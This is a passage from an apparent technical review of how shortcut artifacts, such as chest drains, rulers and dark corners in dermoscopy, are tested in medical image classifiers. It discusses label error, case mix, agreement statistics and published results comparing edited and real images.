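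Cheplygina and colleagues trained drain detectors on their non-expert labels, and the best had an encouraging AUROC of about 0.90 on a held-out set labelled by the radiologist. They nevertheless advise against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm is better than another, because evaluation needs experts. This warning applies to natural-subgroup tests, since they are evaluations.

Neither NIH set includes images without pneumothorax, so neither can show whether drains cause false alarms. Researchers have used drain detectors to fill this gap. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) searched reports from the MIMIC-CXR archive for terms such as "chest tube" and "pigtail catheter", trained a detector on the resulting labels and ran it on the NIH images. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) trained a detector on NEATX and ran it on the NIH images without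 pneumothorax.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, reused those NEATX-based labels and found them unreliable. Of five images they inspected, three were labelled "no drain" but contained one. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. Their counts also suggest that some images without a drain are labelled "drain", since 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without pneumothorax (46%) have that label. The rates that Olesen and colleagues report for hand-labelled CheXpert images without pneumothorax are lower, at 23.0% for men and 14.7% for women.

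### Who drops out when a detector keeps only confident labels

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* trained a drain detector on the hand-labelled CheXpert images. The detector's AUROC was 0.84 on 60 balanced images. The researchers then ran it on all the frontal radiographs in CheXpert and kept only images that scored below the 0.1 quantile or above the 0.9 quantile of the validation scores, which discards about four-fifths of the images.

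The remaining labels should be more accurate than an AUROC of 0.84 suggests, but the remaining images are no longer typical. The discarded images probably include small, faint and partly hidden drains, as well as chests crossed by other tubes and cables that resemble drains. This leaves a comparison between patients with an obvious drain and patients with nothing like one. Because patients with several tubes are likely to be sicker than patients with none, these two groups may differ in case mix more than patients with and without drains usually do.

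The detector may also have learned its own shortcut, treating a collapsed lung as evidence of a drain. About half of the hand-labelled CheXpert images with pneumothorax contain a drain, a much larger share than among images without pneumothorax. The detector's most confident "drain" images would then tend to show large pneumothoraces, and its most confident "no drain" images healthy lungs. Images of untreated pneumothorax would often be discarded for their intermediate scores or wrongly labelled "drain". NEATX avoids this problem because all its images come from the pneumothorax class, but this also means that a detector trained on NEATX alone has had no examples of patients without the disease.

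In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent, a program that writes and runs its own code, to train a drain detector on NEATX. On held-out NEATX images, the detector found every drain and was right in 97.1% of cases. Its threshold was only 0.05 because the priority was to avoid missing drains. Zhao and colleagues used the detector to label NIH-CXR14 and all their external datasets. They acknowledge that nobody verified these labels and that some may be wrong. Labelling every image avoids excluding any patients, but it means that doubtful cases are labelled too. The held-out score is little evidence of how well the detector labels those cases, because Cheplygina and colleagues had removed them from NEATX.

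### Crossing the labels with the diagnosis, and matching

Researchers then count the labelled images by diagnosis. These counts from Mikołajczyk and colleagues cover 1,000 real skin images of each class. An image can have several artifacts.

| | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 211 | 287 |
| Frame | 57 | 251 |
| Other | 201 | 402 |
| No artifact at all | 269 | 141 |

The table shows which images are aligned and which are conflicting. In it, both rulers and frames are associated with "malignant". *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023), citing earlier research, links frames to malignant lesions but rulers to benign ones. Both papers may be right about different images. A benign mole with a ruler would be conflicting for a classifier trained on the first paper's images but aligned for one trained on the second's, so the table has to come from the classifier's own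 training data.

How an artifact is defined also affects how often it is labelled. "Frame" here includes vignetting, and frames appear in 5.7% of benign and 25.1% of malignant images. The overall rate therefore can't exceed 25.1%, yet Wegley and colleagues found a rate of 36% for vignetting alone. Either the images differ a great deal, or one team counted faint shadows that the other ignored.

The comparison group also depends on whether "artifact-free" means free of the tested artifact or free of all artifacts. Of the benign images, 789 have no ruler, but only 269 have no artifact of any kind. An insertion test adds a ruler and leaves any hair or frame in place, so the 789 images match it more closely, provided that other artifacts are about as common in them as in the images with rulers.

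The comparison images must also be new to the classifier. In *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, all 6,126 clean images are in the training set, and the test set has only images with dark corners. Measuring a natural gap would require keeping some of the clean images out of training.

The last step is to make the groups comparable. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which compares demographic groups, does this by sampling the same combinations of findings and labels for every group. Olesen and colleagues found that a pneumothorax classifier's AUROC differed significantly between men and women on CheXpert test images with the natural distribution of drains, but there was no significant difference when they equalised the share of drains in the two groups. They did not match patients on other diseases, which they mention as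 another possible explanation.

*Prevalence calibration* balances its test images across the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. The groups are equally large, but drained lungs may still look different from undrained ones. The researchers also kept one image per patient, preferring images with pneumothorax and conflicting images. If a patient had one radiograph before the drain went in and another afterwards, they would have kept the first. The drained cases would then come mostly from patients with no earlier pneumothorax image in the data, and the test set would lose the before-and-after pairs, which are the closest thing to a matched comparison.

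### What wrong labels do to the gap

Within one diagnosis, let *e*₁ be the true error rate on images with the artifact and *e*₀ the true error rate on images without it. Suppose that a fraction *p*₁ of the images labelled as carriers really are carriers, and a fraction *p*₀ of those labelled as clean really are clean. If mislabelling is unrelated to error, then

error rate on labelled carriers = *p*₁*e*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*e*₀

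error rate on labelled clean images = *p*₀*e*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)*e*₁

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = (*p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1)(*e*₁ − *e*₀)

For example, suppose the true error rates are 30% with a ruler and 10% without, *p*₁ is 0.90 and *p*₀ is 0.95. The images labelled as having a ruler then have an error rate of 28%, and those labelled as not having one have an error rate of 11%, so the measured gap is 17 points instead of 20. If the labels are no better than random, *p*₁ + *p*₀ is 1 and the measured gap disappears.

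Wrong labels also affect a removal test, but by a different factor. An image falsely labelled as a carrier has no artifact to remove, so even with perfect edits, a 20-point effect is measured as *p*₁ × 20, or 18 points. The two tests can therefore disagree slightly because of the labels alone. With a *p*₀ of 0.70, the disagreement is larger, since the removal test still gives 18 points and the other test gives 12.

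Researchers can correct for this by hand-checking a random sample of each labelled group and dividing the gap by the resulting factor. They have to do this separately for each diagnosis because *p*₁ depends on how common the artifact is. The detector of Zhao and colleagues missed no drains on the held-out NEATX images, so its 2.9% of errors were all false alarms. If 46% of those images had drains, *p*₁ was about 0.94 and the false alarm rate on drain-free images was about 5.4%. At that rate, *p*₁ would be 0.82 in a group where 20% of images have drains, and about 0.5 in a group where 5% do. The natural gap for patients without pneumothorax could therefore shrink much more than the gap for patients with it.

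The labels that Pedersen and colleagues questioned could be less accurate. Suppose that 20% of the NIH test images without pneumothorax contain a drain, a share similar to that in the hand-labelled CheXpert images. Since 46% are labelled "drain", at most 44% of those labels would be right, and a true 20-point gap would be measured as 9 points or less.

The formula fails if mislabelling is related to classifier error, and wrong labels can then make the gap look larger. Suppose that 80 of 100 benign moles with rulers have an obvious ruler and an error rate of 35%, while the other 20 have a faint ruler and an error rate of 10%, the same as moles without rulers. The true gap is 20 points, but a detector that misses all the faint rulers and makes no other mistakes gives a gap of 25 points. This seems realistic, since an artifact that is hard to detect may also have little influence on the classifier.

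### Case mix with perfect labels

Even with better labels, patients with and without drains still differ. Those with drains are usually already being treated, so the lung may have partly or fully re-expanded by the time of the radiograph.

The diagnosis label may be out of date after treatment. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* notes that some NIH-CXR14 images taken after treatment still have positive labels. If the lung has re-expanded but the label is still "pneumothorax", a classifier that correctly finds no pneumothorax will count as wrong. Such cases raise the error rate on images with drains, while a drain shortcut lowers it because the drain points to the labelled diagnosis. These effects could cancel out, leaving a natural gap near zero even in a classifier that relies heavily on drains.

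Ink causes a similar problem in skin images. According to Wegley and colleagues, clinicians usually apply it to outline areas of interest. A benign mole marked with ink has therefore probably worried someone, and it may look more like a melanoma than an unmarked one does.

Artifacts can also occur together. Weng and colleagues give the example of pacemakers that often appear with text markers. A difference in AUROC between groups of images could not show which of the two the classifier was using.

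Matching can reduce these differences if the data record them. In the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax dataset, radiologists outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel and another team labelled drains, so researchers could match drained and undrained cases on the visible size of the pneumothorax. To match moles with and without ink, they would need a record of how suspicious each mole looked before anyone marked it.

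### Empty cells

Matching is impossible when one group has no images. In the ISIC images, colour patches appear only with benign lesions, so the conflicting subgroup (malignant lesions with patches) is empty and the natural gap for malignant lesions is undefined. An insertion test still gives a number, but there are no real images to check it against. Agreement on benign images would not validate the test for malignant ones, because the artifact may affect malignant lesions differently.

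Some artifacts are missing from a whole collection. Bissoto and colleagues found no gel borders or patches in Atlas, their second dermoscopy dataset. Other subgroups contain very few images. In the test split that Pedersen and colleagues made from PadChest, a Spanish radiograph collection, only 4 of the 82 pneumothorax images come from the manufacturer whose images contain an "R" marker, too few to estimate a useful error rate.

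Researchers can also leave out one combination of disease and artifact by design. The test sets in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* combine drained and undrained pneumothorax cases in different proportions, but none of the images without pneumothorax show a drain. The test sets can therefore show whether the classifier misses more undrained cases, but not whether drains cause false positives.

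A cell may also contain images that are little use for the comparison. Mikołajczyk and colleagues found frames in 84 of 1,000 benign images from one of their GANs and in 365 of 1,000 malignant ones. The benign frames were almost invisible, while the malignant ones were large black circles or strong vignettes. Comparing errors on the two sets would therefore be a poor way to measure how a heavy black frame affects a model's errors on benign moles. The same could happen with real images if clinics that see more cancers use different instruments.

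Images from a second archive could fill an empty cell, but every image in that cell would then come from a different hospital and camera. Any difference in error rate could be due to those instead of the artifact.

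## How agreement between the two tests is scored

Researchers need many pairs of measurements to tell whether larger insertion effects usually go with larger natural gaps. They can get these pairs by varying the image, the artifact or the classifier. A single pair, such as an insertion effect of 8 points and a natural gap of 20 points, shows only that the two results differ in size for one classifier and one artifact.

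### Three kinds of comparison

A comparison across images uses one classifier and takes one pair of results from each image. It is meant to show which of the classifier's results to distrust. For example, a clinic might ask for a second opinion on any photograph whose score changes a lot when software removes the ruler. But an ordinary photograph can't provide a complete pair, because it shows whether the classifier is wrong with the ruler but not whether it would be right without it. Checking both requires photographs of the same lesion with and without the artifact. With the photographs from the surgical-marker study, researchers could paste ink into each of the 130 unmarked images and compare the change in score with the change that real ink caused on the same lesion.

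A comparison across artifacts also uses one classifier, but each artifact supplies a pair. A developer can use it to decide which artifact to deal with first. A hidden change in the edited images can make this ranking wrong. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) found an example in *Dataset Interfaces*, using a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They asked an image generator for plates on grass, and the classifier recognised only 2% of them, which would put grass near the top of a list of problems. But the generated plates were almost all empty, and plates in ImageNet usually hold food. With a generator adapted to ImageNet's own plates, accuracy was 75% on grass, down from 90%, and 6% for empty plates. Vendrow and colleagues then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, and confirmed that emptiness was the problem.

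Real photographs can also differ in ways that are easy to miss. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated images with increasingly heavy snow, rain and fog, and compared one classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on real photographs of bad weather. Accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% until the weather was fairly heavy and then fell, but never as low as on the real photographs. They suspect that the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise, which in medical imaging would be called case mix.

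In a comparison across classifiers, the artifact stays the same and each classifier supplies one pair of results. A hospital choosing between two products needs this comparison, as does a developer checking whether retraining helped. Agreement in one kind of comparison doesn't imply agreement in another. If ink causes more errors than rulers in every classifier, the two tests could agree perfectly that ink is worse, even if results with pasted ink don't predict which of two classifiers makes fewer errors on images with real ink. If a study pools pairs from several artifacts and several classifiers, its correlation could come entirely from differences between artifacts.

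### Correlation, order, direction and size

Let *xᵢ* be the result of the editing test for pair *i*, *yᵢ* the natural gap, and *n* the number of pairs. Pearson's correlation is

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²)

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the means. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

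Kendall's rank correlation uses only the order. It takes every possible pair of classifiers and asks whether both tests put the same one first. If *C* is the number of times they do and *D* the number of times they don't, then, without ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

A Kendall's τ of 0.5 means that the two tests put 75% of the pairs in the same order. Some studies instead use Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks.

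Agreement in sign is the share of cases in which both tests show an increase in errors or both show a decrease. The mean absolute error is (1/*n*) Σ |*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*|, the average distance between the two results. The calibration slope is *b* in the best-fitting line *y* = *a* + *bx*, and it equals *r* times the standard deviation of the natural gaps divided by that of the editing results. If the editing test predicts the natural gap exactly, *b* is 1 and *a* is 0.

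In the invented example below, a developer measures the effect of a pasted ruler on four classifiers, and two hospitals measure the natural gap for the same four. All results are in percentage points.

| | Insertion effect | Natural gap, first hospital | Natural gap, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Classifier B | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| Classifier C | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifier D | 5 | 15 | 2 |
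| Pearson's *r* with the insertion effect | | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall's τ | | 1 | 1 |
| Same sign | | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Mean absolute error | | 6 | 3 |
| Calibration slope | | 3 | 1 |

Both correlations are perfect at both hospitals. But at the first hospital, every gap is three times the insertion effect, perhaps because the real rulers are larger than the pasted one. At the second, the moles with rulers are easier to classify, which lowers every gap by 3 points and turns two of them from positive to negative. Case mix doesn't change the correlation if it adds the same amount to every classifier's gap. It lowers the correlation only if it affects some classifiers more than others.

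The choice of statistic therefore depends on the decision. Either hospital could use the insertion test to pick the best of the four classifiers. But if the first hospital's limit was 10 extra errors per 100 benign moles, C and D would have wrongly passed the insertion test. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), which covers the same problem for computer-generated faces, treats ranking the models correctly as the minimum requirement for a synthetic test, even if its accuracy scores are off.

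Sign agreement can be high, and mean absolute error low, for uninteresting reasons. If an artifact raises every classifier's error rate, any edit that also raises every classifier's error rate will produce perfect sign agreement. And if the natural gaps are all close to zero, an edit that has no effect will have a small mean absolute error.

### Generated scanners and sexes against real ones

Stammel and colleagues made the most explicit comparison of this kind, testing whether generated images predict how classifiers perform on real images from another group of patients or another scanner. They used the same classifiers for both tests and reported correlation, direction and size.

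The classifiers were trained on images from two public collections, PadChest and EMBED. The PadChest classifiers were trained to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs, and the EMBED classifiers were trained to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density. Each PadChest classifier was trained on images from only one manufacturer's scanners (Philips or IDC) or from patients of only one recorded sex. The EMBED classifiers were trained on images from only one scanner model, the Selenia Dimensions.

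Stammel and colleagues then measured each classifier's performance on familiar test images, on the same kind of images after a generator had changed the scanner or sex, and on real images from the other group. The generator encodes an image as a set of numbers meant to capture the patient's anatomy. It then replaces the recorded scanner or sex with the other value and rebuilds the image from the same numbers. For each classifier, the synthetic result is the change in performance between the familiar images and the generated ones, and the real result is the change between the familiar images and the real images from the other group.

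The real radiographs came from the matched cohorts described earlier, and the researchers matched the real mammograms on density category. The generated test sets had the same size and mix of diagnoses as the matched cohorts. The performance measure for PadChest was average precision, which summarises what share of the flagged images show pneumonia over all thresholds, and for EMBED it was an AUROC averaged over the four density categories. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

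Three network designs, each trained from three random starting points, gave nine classifiers for every training group. The scanner change and the sex change each had two training groups, so each gave 18 paired observations. Changing both at once required four training groups, such as men on Philips scanners, and gave 36 pairs. The nine EMBED classifiers were each tested on three other scanners, which gave 27 pairs.

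As a baseline, the researchers applied five simple perturbations to the familiar images at a fixed strength: changes in gamma, contrast, brightness and sharpness, and a blur.

| Change | Pairs | *r* | τ | Same direction | Best simple perturbation, *r* and τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (PadChest) | 18 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Sex (PadChest) | 18 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 83% | about 0.47 and at most 0.36 |
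| Scanner and sex (PadChest) | 36 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 100% | 0.44 and 0.43 |
| Scanner (EMBED) | 27 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 96% | weaker than the generated images |

The next table gives the mean absolute error for each target group, which is the group that supplied the real images.

| Target group | Generated images | Five simple perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.013 | 0.018 to 0.027 |
| Women | 0.011 | 0.017 to 0.037 |
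| IDC | 0.032 | 0.031 to 0.086 |
| Philips | 0.017 | 0.041 to 0.045 |
| Philips, men | 0.003 | 0.016 to 0.023 |
| Philips, women | 0.008 | 0.011 to 0.018 |
| IDC, men | 0.009 | 0.013 to 0.044 |
| IDC, women | 0.032 | 0.083 to 0.122 |
| Senograph 2000D (EMBED) | 0.031 | 0.033 to 0.040 |
| Lorad Selenia (EMBED) | 0.007 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| Clearview CSm (EMBED) | 0.003 | 0.013 to 0.019 |

The generated images have a smaller error than the simple perturbations in nine of the eleven rows, often by a lot. Their error is slightly larger on IDC and on the Lorad scanner. The perturbations' error on Lorad is probably small only because they hardly changed the mammography classifiers' performance, and real Lorad images seem to have changed it little too. On the Senograph 2000D, the generated images correctly indicated a drop in performance but understated it, and their error was barely smaller than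 that of the best perturbation.

The simple perturbations are a weak baseline, however. A blur is the same for every target scanner, so for an EMBED classifier it predicts the same drop on all three. The real drops differ, so its correlation could not have been very high. A blur also can't easily predict an improvement, and performance was better on the real IDC images than on the familiar ones. The generator was set up to imitate a specific target scanner. A fairer baseline would also take the target scanner into account, for instance by predicting, for every classifier, the average change that other classifiers show on that scanner.

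### Two clusters in the scanner result

For the scanner change in PadChest, *r* is 0.93 but τ is only 0.49. One explanation is that the 18 observations form two clusters, because the nine classifiers tested on Philips images got worse while the nine tested on IDC images got better. A line through two distant clusters fits well even if the order within each cluster is random. With no relation inside the clusters, *r* would still reach 0.93 if their centres were about seven within-cluster standard deviations apart on both tests.

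Kendall's τ allows a more precise check because it counts pairs. Eighteen classifiers make 153 pairs, 81 of which combine classifiers from different clusters. The generated images predicted the right direction of change for all 18 classifiers. If every classifier tested on Philips images really got worse and every one tested on IDC images really got better, the two tests must agree on the order of all 81 pairs. Those pairs alone would give a τ of 81/153, or 0.53, if agreements and disagreements cancelled out in the other 72.

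The reported τ of 0.49 is slightly lower. It means that agreements outnumber disagreements by 75, so there must have been 33 agreements and 39 disagreements within the clusters. The generated images therefore predicted which scanner would cause trouble, but ranked the nine classifiers for each scanner no better than chance. If one or two classifiers went against the trend of their cluster, the ranking within clusters was a little better.

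The same arithmetic makes the sex result look stronger than its lower *r* suggests. A τ of 0.70 means 107 more agreements than disagreements. At most 81 of that excess can come from pairs in different clusters, so at least 26 must come from the 72 pairs within clusters, which gives a within-cluster τ of at least 0.36. For the combined changes, with four clusters of nine, the minimum is about 0.24. So in these two experiments, the generated images do seem to help predict which classifier a given change will harm more. This could still partly reflect differences between the three network designs, since each cluster contains three copies of each.

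In the mammography experiment, 243 of the 351 pairs involve different scanners. If the three scanners had caused clearly different drops and the ranking from the generated images had placed them in the right order for every classifier, τ would have been 0.69 even with same-scanner pairs ranked at chance. The reported τ is 0.53, so the ranking must have had some scanners out of order or been worse than chance for classifiers on the same scanner. Stammel and colleagues warn that their observations are not fully independent, so they give no p-values.

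The study also differs from a test of rulers or drains. The generator's training data included images from the target scanners and the target sex, but these came without diagnoses and from patients not used for testing. The generator therefore had examples of what it had to imitate, and Stammel and colleagues limit their claim to changes that such training data represent. This limit is less of a problem for rulers, because researchers can usually find real rulers to copy.

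A more serious difference is that scanner and sex affect the whole image, so nobody can cut them out and paste them elsewhere, and no image is free of them. Generating an image with the sex changed may also alter whatever else differs between men's and women's images, including how the technician took them. The classifiers also could not have learned scanner or sex as a shortcut, because each saw only one scanner or one sex in training. Their performance changed because the new images were unfamiliar. A classifier that relies on chest drains, by contrast, saw many drains in training, and its mistakes come from what it learned about them. Chest radiograph studies that train classifiers with a known bias are closer to the chest drain case.

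### How noise hides agreement

Natural subgroups are often small, which makes their error rates imprecise. If a classifier gets 30% of 50 images wrong, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±13 points, from 17% to 43%. The natural gap is at least as uncertain, since the error rate on artifact-free images adds noise. Narrowing the interval to ±4 points would take about 500 images with the artifact.

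A dataset can have many images but too few cases of disease to measure a miss rate precisely. The smallest matched cohort in the study by Stammel and colleagues has 910 images but only 65 cases of pneumonia. If a classifier missed 30% of those cases, the interval around its miss rate would be about ±11 percentage points.

Editing tests have less of this noise because they compare each image with itself. If pasting in a ruler changes a model's prediction from "benign" to "malignant" for 8% of 500 benign moles, and never does the reverse, the 95% interval around the 8-point effect is about ±2.4 points. Researchers can also use every ruler-free image they have, and there are usually many more of these than images with rulers.

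Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, measured how much a small real test set can distort a comparison. They trained a classifier five times to detect COVID-19 in slices from chest CT scans, then ranked patient groups, defined by sex and age, by how well it worked on them. Seven groups had enough data to be ranked. The ranking from a smaller real test set of 16,761 slices from 187 patients agreed only moderately (Spearman correlation 0.61) with the ranking from a large real reference set of 71,037 slices from 746 other patients. Both sets came from the same source, so much of the disagreement was probably noise.

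A generated set as large as the reference ranked the groups perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00, but its performance estimates were still off. Performance was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. For groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the average error was 0.081 for the generated set and 0.183 for the small real set. For larger groups, it was 0.178 for the generated set and 0.070 for the small real set. A real test set gets less noisy as it grows, but generating more images doesn't remove a generator's bias.

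The perfect ranking somewhat overstates how well the generator works, because the generator had learned from many of the reference patients. Its training images came from a part of the data that Ibrahim and colleagues later pooled with other images and divided into the large and small real sets. They also made the comparison across groups for only one kind of classifier, and they leave open whether generated patients can rank different classifiers.

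Noise lowers the correlation between two tests even when they measure exactly the same thing. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its results that reflects real differences and not noise. If the errors of the two tests are independent,

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If the editing test has a reliability of 0.9 and the natural gap has a reliability of 0.5, a perfect underlying correlation would be observed as *r* = √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67. A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a natural subgroup of 50 images, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the true gaps of different classifiers also have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, half the observed variation is noise. With 200 images, the reliability would be 0.8 and the observed correlation 0.85.

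Noise affects the other statistics differently. Noise of 6.5 points produces a mean absolute error of about 5 points on its own, and it gives a true gap of 5 points the wrong sign about one time in five. The calibration slope is less affected, because noise in the natural gap makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. Only noise in the editing test flattens the slope, here multiplying it by 0.9. Wrong artifact labels, unlike noise, shrink the gap itself.

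These figures are too pessimistic when all the classifiers are tested on the same natural images, because they treat each classifier's noise as independent. If the 50 images include many difficult moles, every classifier's gap will be too large, but the order of the classifiers may hardly change. Researchers can estimate the reliability directly by randomly splitting the natural images into two halves, calculating every classifier's gap in each half, and correlating the two sets of gaps. The full set will be somewhat more reliable than either half.

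Noise can also make the tests seem to agree more than they do. A removal test and a natural gap both use the error rate on real images with the artifact. If a classifier does unusually badly on those images by chance, both results may be too large. Similarly, an insertion test and the natural gap both use the error rate on artifact-free images. Stammel and colleagues subtract the same performance figure on familiar images from both the generated and the real result, so some of the agreement within their clusters may come from noise in that figure. Using a different half of the shared images for each test would avoid the problem.

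### The ImageNet precedent

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had studied a similar question in everyday photographs several years earlier, with far more classifiers. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions used edited images, with added noise, blur, simulated fog or tiny adversarial changes designed to cause mistakes. Others used only real images, such as ImageNetV2, a second test set that some of the same researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.

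Their first finding was that accuracy gets in the way. A classifier that does better on the original test set nearly always does better on ImageNetV2, and the trend is almost perfect. Two sets of accuracies can therefore correlate across classifiers simply because good classifiers are good at everything. To remove this influence, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

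where acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier *f* on the original test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed one, and β gives the accuracy on the changed set that one would expect from an ordinary classifier with the same acc₁. A classifier with ρ = 0 does no better than its general quality would predict.

With this measure, most of the agreement disappeared. Across the classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted the results on real images better than the average over all corruptions did, but training on those corruptions did not help much on real images.

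The result is less discouraging for ruler tests than it looks. Blurred photographs and ImageNetV2 differ from ordinary test images in different ways, so there was no reason to expect one to predict the other, whereas a pasted ruler has a real counterpart. There was also little variation to predict. In the best case that Taori and colleagues cite, a network trained on vastly more images reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The lesson about accuracy still applies, though. Error rates on images with pasted rulers and with real rulers would probably correlate across classifiers even if none of them used rulers, so a comparison should use the changes in error, not the error rates themselves.

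Later studies found higher correlations, partly because they measured a different quantity. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, compared plain drops in accuracy across 21 classifiers. For ImageNetV2, two existing sets of corruptions had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92. The choice of corruptions made some difference. Averaged over five real test sets, the correlation was 0.67 for random selections of six corruptions from two broad types, and 0.75 for selections of eighteen spread evenly over six types.

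The ranking of classifiers can also depend on how strong the edit is. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on generated changes of increasing strength. When they gradually turned photographs into paintings, one network did best for slight changes but worse than others for strong ones. Similarly, a test with one small ruler might rank classifiers differently than a test with a large one.

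Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, come closest to a like-for-like comparison. They took networks that label every pixel of a street scene and compared their performance in simulated and real bad weather. Averaged over all conditions, the correlation was 0.76, and they conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones. But they did not adjust for the networks' general quality, so some of the correlation probably arises because better networks do better in both settings.

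The results for single conditions vary widely. Simulated snow had a correlation of 0.87 with real snow, even though it looked different to a human observer. Simulated fog had a correlation of only 0.35 with real fog, and a change in brightness only 0.27 with real night. Simulated frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. How convincing a pasted ruler looks to people may therefore be a poor guide to how well it substitutes for a real one when testing a classifier.

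## Dermoscopy: dark corners, colour patches, ink and rulers

*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the same classifiers on thousands of real images with dark corners and on edited copies with the corners removed. The study was looking for the best way to deal with dark corners. It did not calculate a natural gap or compare it with the effect of removal, but its published figures allow a rough comparison, and the results are very different for large and small corners.

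### Real dark corners, before and after removal

The first classifier was a standard network that the researchers trained from scratch to tell melanomas from other lesions. None of its 5,512 training images had dark corners, and neither did the 614 validation images used to decide when to stop training. All 4,124 test images had real dark corners. Melanomas made up half of every set. The researchers sorted the test images by corner size into small, medium, large and "other", which appears to mean corners that cover less than 1% of the image.

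They then removed the corners with two inpainting methods. Navier-Stokes extends lines of equal brightness into the gap, and Telea fills the gap from the edge inwards with averages of nearby pixels.

The classifier called almost every non-melanoma a melanoma when the image had large dark corners (specificity 0.01). Inpainting raised specificity to 0.43 with Navier-Stokes and 0.50 with Telea. For images with small corners, specificity was 0.32 before inpainting and 0.30 after.

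A natural gap also requires the error rate on non-melanomas without dark corners, which the paper doesn't report. It reports an accuracy of 0.82 on the corner-free validation images. Because the two classes are equally large, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Specificity would be lowest, at about 0.64, if the classifier caught every melanoma, so it was wrong on at most about 36% of the non-melanomas. The last two columns below follow from these figures.

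| Corner size | Non-melanomas | Error with the real corner | After Navier-Stokes | After Telea | Effect by removal | Natural gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 909 | 68% | 70% | 70% | −2 points | at least 32 points |
| Medium | 488 | 76% | 74% | 70% | 2 to 6 points | at least 40 points |
| Large | 423 | 99% | 57% | 50% | 42 to 49 points | at least 63 points |
| Other | 242 | 74% | 73% | 73% | 1 point | at least 38 points |

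Large corners greatly increase false alarms in both tests. For smaller corners, the gap between real images with and without them is also large, but removing the corner hardly changes anything. Counting errors alone would therefore attribute a third of the decisions on these lesions to small corners, which is probably wrong.

The "other" images are the best evidence that something besides dark corners makes the test images harder. They have almost no dark corner, yet the classifier's AUROC on them is only 0.65, compared with 0.88 on the validation images. The non-melanomas may be one reason. To balance the test set, Pewton and colleagues added 1,493 images that an earlier balanced dataset had left out, and these make up 72% of the test set's non-melanomas. The validation images, by contrast, come from the same shuffled pool as the training images. The researchers also kept the version of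 the network with the highest validation accuracy, which slightly inflates the validation AUROC.

Combining all corner sizes hides the contrast. Over the whole test set, inpainting raised specificity from 0.23 to 0.31 or 0.34, an improvement Pewton and colleagues call marginal. Nearly all of it comes from the images with large corners, which make up only a fifth of the set.

### A failure without a shortcut

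The classifier's training images had no dark corners, so it could not have learned to associate them with melanoma. Its failure on images with large corners is therefore not a shortcut by the definition used here, even though the removal test and the natural gap both suggest that the corners cause it.

Pewton and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. Some melanomas are dark brown or black, so a classifier that has learned to associate dark areas with melanoma may classify an image with a large black surround as melanoma. The corner could also cause errors because it is unfamiliar. Either way, the tests correctly predict the errors, which is enough for a clinic deciding whether to use the classifier on such images. A developer who wants to fix the problem also needs to know the cause. The training data here had no link between corners and melanoma, so trying to remove one would not help.

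### Training on synthetic corners

Pewton and colleagues trained two more classifiers on the same images with synthetic corners added. The crude corner is a solid black surround with a hard edge. The realistic corner has a blurred edge, so the skin fades into black, and it looks much like a real corner in close-up.

On real images with large corners, specificity was 0.13 for the classifier trained with crude corners and 0.80 for the one trained with realistic corners. But the second classifier missed 61% of the melanomas (sensitivity 0.39), compared with 1% for the classifier trained without corners.

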